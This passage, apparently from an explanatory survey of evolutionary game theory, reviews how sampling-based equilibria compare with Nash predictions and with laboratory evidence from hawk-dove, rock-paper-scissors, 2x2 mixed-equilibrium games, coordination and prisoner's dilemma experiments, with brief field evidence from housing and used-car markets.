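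Salant and Cherry mainly studied situations in which an action becomes less attractive as more people take it, such as driving on a congested road. They proved that such situations have exactly one equilibrium with sampling, for any sample size and any of these methods of inference, even when people differ in both. But that equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium.

In one example, a share α of people take an action that costs each of them α⁴, and the benefit varies evenly across people from 0 to 1. At the Nash equilibrium, 72 per cent take it. Suppose instead that each person observes one other and assumes everyone acts the same way. Those who see someone not taking the action expect no cost and take it, while those who see someone taking it expect a cost of 1 and don't. So α = 1 − α, and only half the population takes the action. With two observations, the share is 60 per cent.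 Both shares are below the Nash share because the cost rises faster as α grows, so overestimating α raises the expected cost more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

They also studied products that become more valuable as more people adopt them, with benefits that rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. There can be three Nash equilibria, so final adoption may depend on how many people had the product at the start. With small samples there is only one equilibrium, and the starting point no longer matters. With larger samples there can again be as many as three.

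## What experiments show about how people adjust

Experimenters have tested these models by paying people, mostly students, to play small games many times and recording how their choices change. When subjects can see what each strategy currently earns, they mostly move towards the better one. When they have to learn from a series of single encounters, play can settle where one strategy still earns more than the other. This could happen because subjects judge from small samples or because they make random mistakes, and the experiments so far do not distinguish the two explanations well.

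### Hawk-dove in continuous time

In theory, a single population playing hawk-dove settles at the mixed equilibrium, while two populations that meet only each other end up with one all hawks and the other all doves. Oprea and colleagues tested both predictions on the same people, using payoffs that put the mixed equilibrium at two-thirds hawks. They ran eight sessions, each with 12 students (10 in one case) and 20 two-minute periods. In half the periods each subject played against everyone else in the room, and in the other half only against the other group. Subjects could switch strategy at any moment, and their screens showed the payoff table, their own earnings, and their opponents' average choice and average earnings. Subjects did not know which kind of matching was in force.

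With one population, a random draw started the share of hawks at about 50 per cent. It rose to about 67 per cent within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the share jumped to about 67 per cent or higher, then fell about halfway back to 50 per cent, which is the share when everyone in one group plays hawk and everyone in the other plays dove. By the end of a period, one group had at least three more hawks than the other, out of about six people in each. With one population, the difference between the groups was about one hawk, roughly what chance would produce.

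Subjects moved in this direction even though the predicted outcome pays one group 15 and the other 3, while everyone would get 9 if all played dove. Oprea and colleagues found no sign of altruism, but they did see a burst of hawk play early in the two-population periods. Current payoffs do not explain the burst well, and the researchers compare it to a vendetta.

The size of the payoff gap mattered as well as its sign. Someone in the dovish group who faces five hawks and one dove earns 4 as a dove and 2.5 as a hawk. Someone in the hawkish group who faces one hawk and five doves earns 12.5 as a hawk and 8 as a dove. The gap is three times as large for the hawkish group, which came closer to its equilibrium. With one population the gap was even smaller. Against seven hawks and four doves, a hawk earns about 5.5 and a dove 5.2. Subjects in that setting used the better strategy only about 60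 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent by the end of the two-population periods.

The outcome of the previous period also affected how people adjusted. Each period began with randomly assigned strategies, which sometimes put the groups in a region from which theory predicts one particular outcome. The groups reached that outcome about 90 per cent of the time when it was the same as in the previous period, but only about half the time when it was the opposite. A revision protocol that depends only on the present situation leaves out this effect.

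Because the game has two strategies, the experiment tests only whether the better one grows and can't distinguish monotone growth from positive correlation. It also doesn't refute payoff sampling, which Arigapudi and colleagues showed can keep both populations mixed, because these subjects could see what all their opponents were doing and didn't need to judge a strategy from a few trials.

Earlier experiments gave players less information and less time, and had different results. Oprea and colleagues describe one that Friedman published in 1996, in which players chose simultaneously in each of 10 to 16 rounds. Two populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent of cases, and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent. Sampling could explain these results, but 16 rounds may also have been too few.

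Current payoffs predict behaviour poorly when the same two people keep interacting. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs of subjects switch freely between cooperation and defection for 60 seconds. Defection earned more at every moment, yet the pairs cooperated at very high rates. A defector's partner can retaliate a moment later, whereas in a large population no single person's choice provokes such a response. The result is therefore consistent with the population models, but it limits where they apply.

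### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

With three strategies, an experiment can also test whether a population cycles among them. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) gave groups of eight students three versions of the game, all with the same equilibrium of a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. In one version this equilibrium is an ESS, and the population should spiral in towards it. In the other two it is unstable, and the population should cycle forever, clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other.

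Subjects chose a strategy or a mixture of strategies by clicking a point on a triangle. The software coloured each point according to what it would currently earn, so subjects could find the best choice without arithmetic. In some periods they could change their choice at any time, and in others everyone chose at the same time, every nine seconds.

When subjects could move at any time, the groups cycled in the predicted direction in all three games. The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as theory predicts, but never as large as the best response dynamic implies. The replicator equation predicts even larger cycles, which reach the edge of the triangle. Cason and colleagues conclude that noisy best replies, as in logit choice, fit better than either. For comparison, they used noise levels of 2 and 5 points, in games where the equilibrium payoff is 48. At a noise level of 5, someone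 choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 5 points picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time.

This evidence supports a looser version of the assumption than monotone growth or positive correlation. Logit choice can violate both conditions when payoffs are nearly equal, but it usually shifts behavior in the direction they require when payoff gaps are large compared with the noise.

Cycling also raised average earnings. Subjects averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 in the unstable games and between 47.6 and 48.0 in the stable one. They would be expected to average 48 in all three games at equilibrium, and 51.1 in the unstable games if they followed the best-response cycle. A population that never settles can therefore earn more than it would at equilibrium.

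The stable game's result fits the theory least well. Its cycles shrank over successive periods but did not die out, and the groups stayed about as far from equilibrium as if 7 per cent of the population had moved from one strategy to another. Cason and colleagues suggest that people changed their choices in steps large enough to overshoot the equilibrium, as populations with separate generations can. Random variation could also sustain the cycles, because a population that spirals inwards will keep circling in the same direction if erratic choices repeatedly push it away from equilibrium.

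When all players chose simultaneously, Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in their method of counting cycles and reports significant cycles in all the simultaneous-choice treatments.

Neither this experiment nor the hawk-dove one tests imitation. The screens showed averages for the other players, so subjects could not identify a successful individual and copy that person's strategy.

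### Small samples or random mistakes

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, gave subjects much less information. They studied 12 games in which two players each have two strategies and the only equilibrium is mixed. The 864 subjects were students in Bonn. Each played one game for 200 rounds, in a group with four people in each role. Subjects knew the payoff table, but after each round they learned only what their latest opponent had done and earned, and they could not take notes.

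In one game, player 1 gets 1 more from Up than from Down if player 2 chooses Left, and 10 less if player 2 chooses Right. Player 2 gets 1 more from Left than from Right if player 1 chooses Down, and 10 less if player 1 chooses Up.

| | Player 1 chooses Up | Player 2 chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Action sampling, 7 observations | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Payoff sampling, 6 trials of each strategy | 7.1% | 64.5% |
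| Subjects | 7.9% | 69.0% |

Action sampling gets close because a player 2 who recalls seven opponents chooses Left only if all seven chose Down. If one chose Up, the player expects Left to lose 10 against that opponent and gain 6 in total against the others, so chooses Right. When 5.7 per cent of opponents choose Up, a sample of seven contains only Downs 66 per cent of the time.

At the frequencies in the last row, Left earns player 2 about 0.13 more than Right on average. Subjects therefore chose the worse strategy nearly a third of the time but lost very little by it. Random mistakes would produce the same pattern if people make them more often when they lose less by them. Selten and Chmura included that explanation as quantal response equilibrium, in which both sides make logit choices that are consistent with each other. A fifth candidate was impulse balance, in which regret over missed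 payoffs pulls people equally hard towards each strategy, with losses counting double.

Selten and Chmura originally ranked impulse balance as the best fit, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, found errors in the calculations. With these corrected, Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four fitted about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but argued from a different statistical test that both kinds of sampling still fitted better than quantal response over the 12 games as a whole.

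The best-fitting sample size is also uncertain. Arigapudi and colleagues interpret the reanalysis as evidence for samples of 3 to 12. The reply gives a wider range across different sets of games, from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling. Selten and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the small size of the other data sets, one of which has only eight independent groups. Still, if the sample size reflected the limits of people's memory, it shouldn't vary this much between such similar games.

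The 12 games did allow a sharper test because they form six pairs with identical best replies. Nash equilibrium, quantal response and action sampling predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair, but payoff sampling doesn't. It predicts that subjects will choose Left slightly more often in the partner of the game above, 69.1 per cent of the time instead of 64.5, but they chose it much less often, 56.4 per cent of the time instead of 69.0. None of the five theories predicts that fall. The partner game is not constant-sum, so the players can gain by cooperating, and attempts to cooperate may have affected the result.

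All these comparisons use average frequencies for whole groups. They show that the sampling models predict roughly how often groups end up choosing each strategy, but not that any individual chooses by taking a sample. Selten and Chmura presume that people learn in complex ways that differ from person to person.

### Choosing how much people see

An experimenter who controls what subjects observe does not have to infer the sample size. Lyu, Li and Xu (2022), in *Inexact Information, Strategic Sophistication and Equilibrium Transition*, had groups repeatedly play a coordination game in which one equilibrium is better for everyone. According to Arigapudi and colleagues, each group had 14 people, who began with an assigned strategy and after every round saw the latest choices of either two or seven random opponents. Action sampling correctly predicted about 80 per cent of choices.

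That figure should be compared with the 50% of choices that guessing would get right in a game with two strategies. When nearly everyone plays the same strategy, habit and simple copying predict the same choice as action sampling. Cases where the sample favours switching strategy are more informative, but the overall percentage doesn't separate them out.

Lyu and colleagues found that groups moved to the better equilibrium more readily when their information was more accurate. This contradicts the theoretical prediction that small samples, which give less accurate information, help a population leave an equilibrium.

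Lyu and colleagues' evidence points to two reasons. Some subjects deliberately played the strategy of the better equilibrium while it was still losing them money, to teach the others to follow. Subjects with less accurate information responded less to changes in what they saw, which blocked or delayed the move. They seem to have been more cautious than action samplers, closer to someone who starts with a prior belief and updates it.

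A rule that predicts four choices in five can still mispredict which way the group moves if the remaining choices tend in one direction. Arigapudi and colleagues expect less teaching in larger groups, or in games where the two sides prefer different equilibria. To test their theory that unequal information keeps people miscoordinated, they propose showing some subjects what every opponent did in the previous round and showing the rest only their own opponent's choice.

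### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, every version of the assumption that includes movement towards higher payoffs leads to universal defection, but payoff sampling can lead to some cooperation. With two or three trials of each strategy, it predicts a cooperation rate between 24 and 33 per cent, provided the loss from cooperating alone, l, is small enough. Arigapudi and colleagues compare this prediction with Mengel's 2018 survey of 29 laboratory sessions, from 16 papers, in which subjects did not play the same partner repeatedly. On average, those subjects cooperated 37 per cent of the time.

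The condition on l considerably weakens what Arigapudi and colleagues call a good match. The median l in Mengel's sessions is 1, so at least 15 of the 29 had an l of 1 or more. Payoff sampling with two or three trials predicts no cooperation in those sessions if people break ties evenly. Even if cooperation were 33 per cent in all the others, the average would be only 16 per cent, less than half the actual figure.

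Other theories can predict 37 per cent cooperation. People may make random mistakes, dislike earning more than a cooperative partner, or want to repay a partner's kindness. These theories differ in how cooperation should change with l and with g, the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator.

| | Effect of a higher g on cooperation | Effect of a higher l on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff sampling | Little or none | Falls |
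| Noisy choice | Falls | Falls |
| Fairness or reciprocity | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| Mengel's survey | None found | Falls |

If people care about fairness and reciprocity, a higher l, the loss from cooperating with someone who defects, could either increase or decrease cooperation. It makes defecting against a defector more tempting, but it also makes defecting against a cooperator more harmful to them.

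The survey's pattern favours payoff sampling, but less strongly than the table suggests. If people choose by a noisy logit rule and g and l are both 1, a noise level of 1.9 gives 37 per cent cooperation. Doubling l lowers it to 29 per cent, but doubling g lowers it only to 33 per cent, because most opponents defect and g matters only against those who cooperate. An effect of g that small would be hard to detect in 29 sessions that also differ in other ways. A better test would vary l alone and look for the sudden drop that payoff sampling predicts when l passes 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of trials, rather than the gradual decline that noisy choice predicts.

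These experiments also differ from the model, in which payoff samplers don't know the payoffs. Someone who can read the payoff table can see that defection always earns more. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that the model may fit better in "black box" experiments, where subjects don't know the game's structure and see only their own earnings.

### Evidence from housing and used cars

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct, because researchers rarely know what buyers and sellers have observed. Arigapudi and colleagues cite a study of the Dutch housing market by Koster and Rouwendal, who found that many sellers set list prices so low that they would maximise profit only if the sellers discounted the future at up to 50 per cent a year. Sellers who had seen only a few sales might make this mistake, but the data do not separate experienced sellers from inexperienced ones. An older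 study by Genesove and Mayer distinguished owner-occupiers from investors and found systematic differences in their list prices.

In Larsen's study of used-car auctions, failed bargaining cost between 12 and 23 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Testing whether small samples of past deals caused any of this loss would require a record of the deals each trader knew about.
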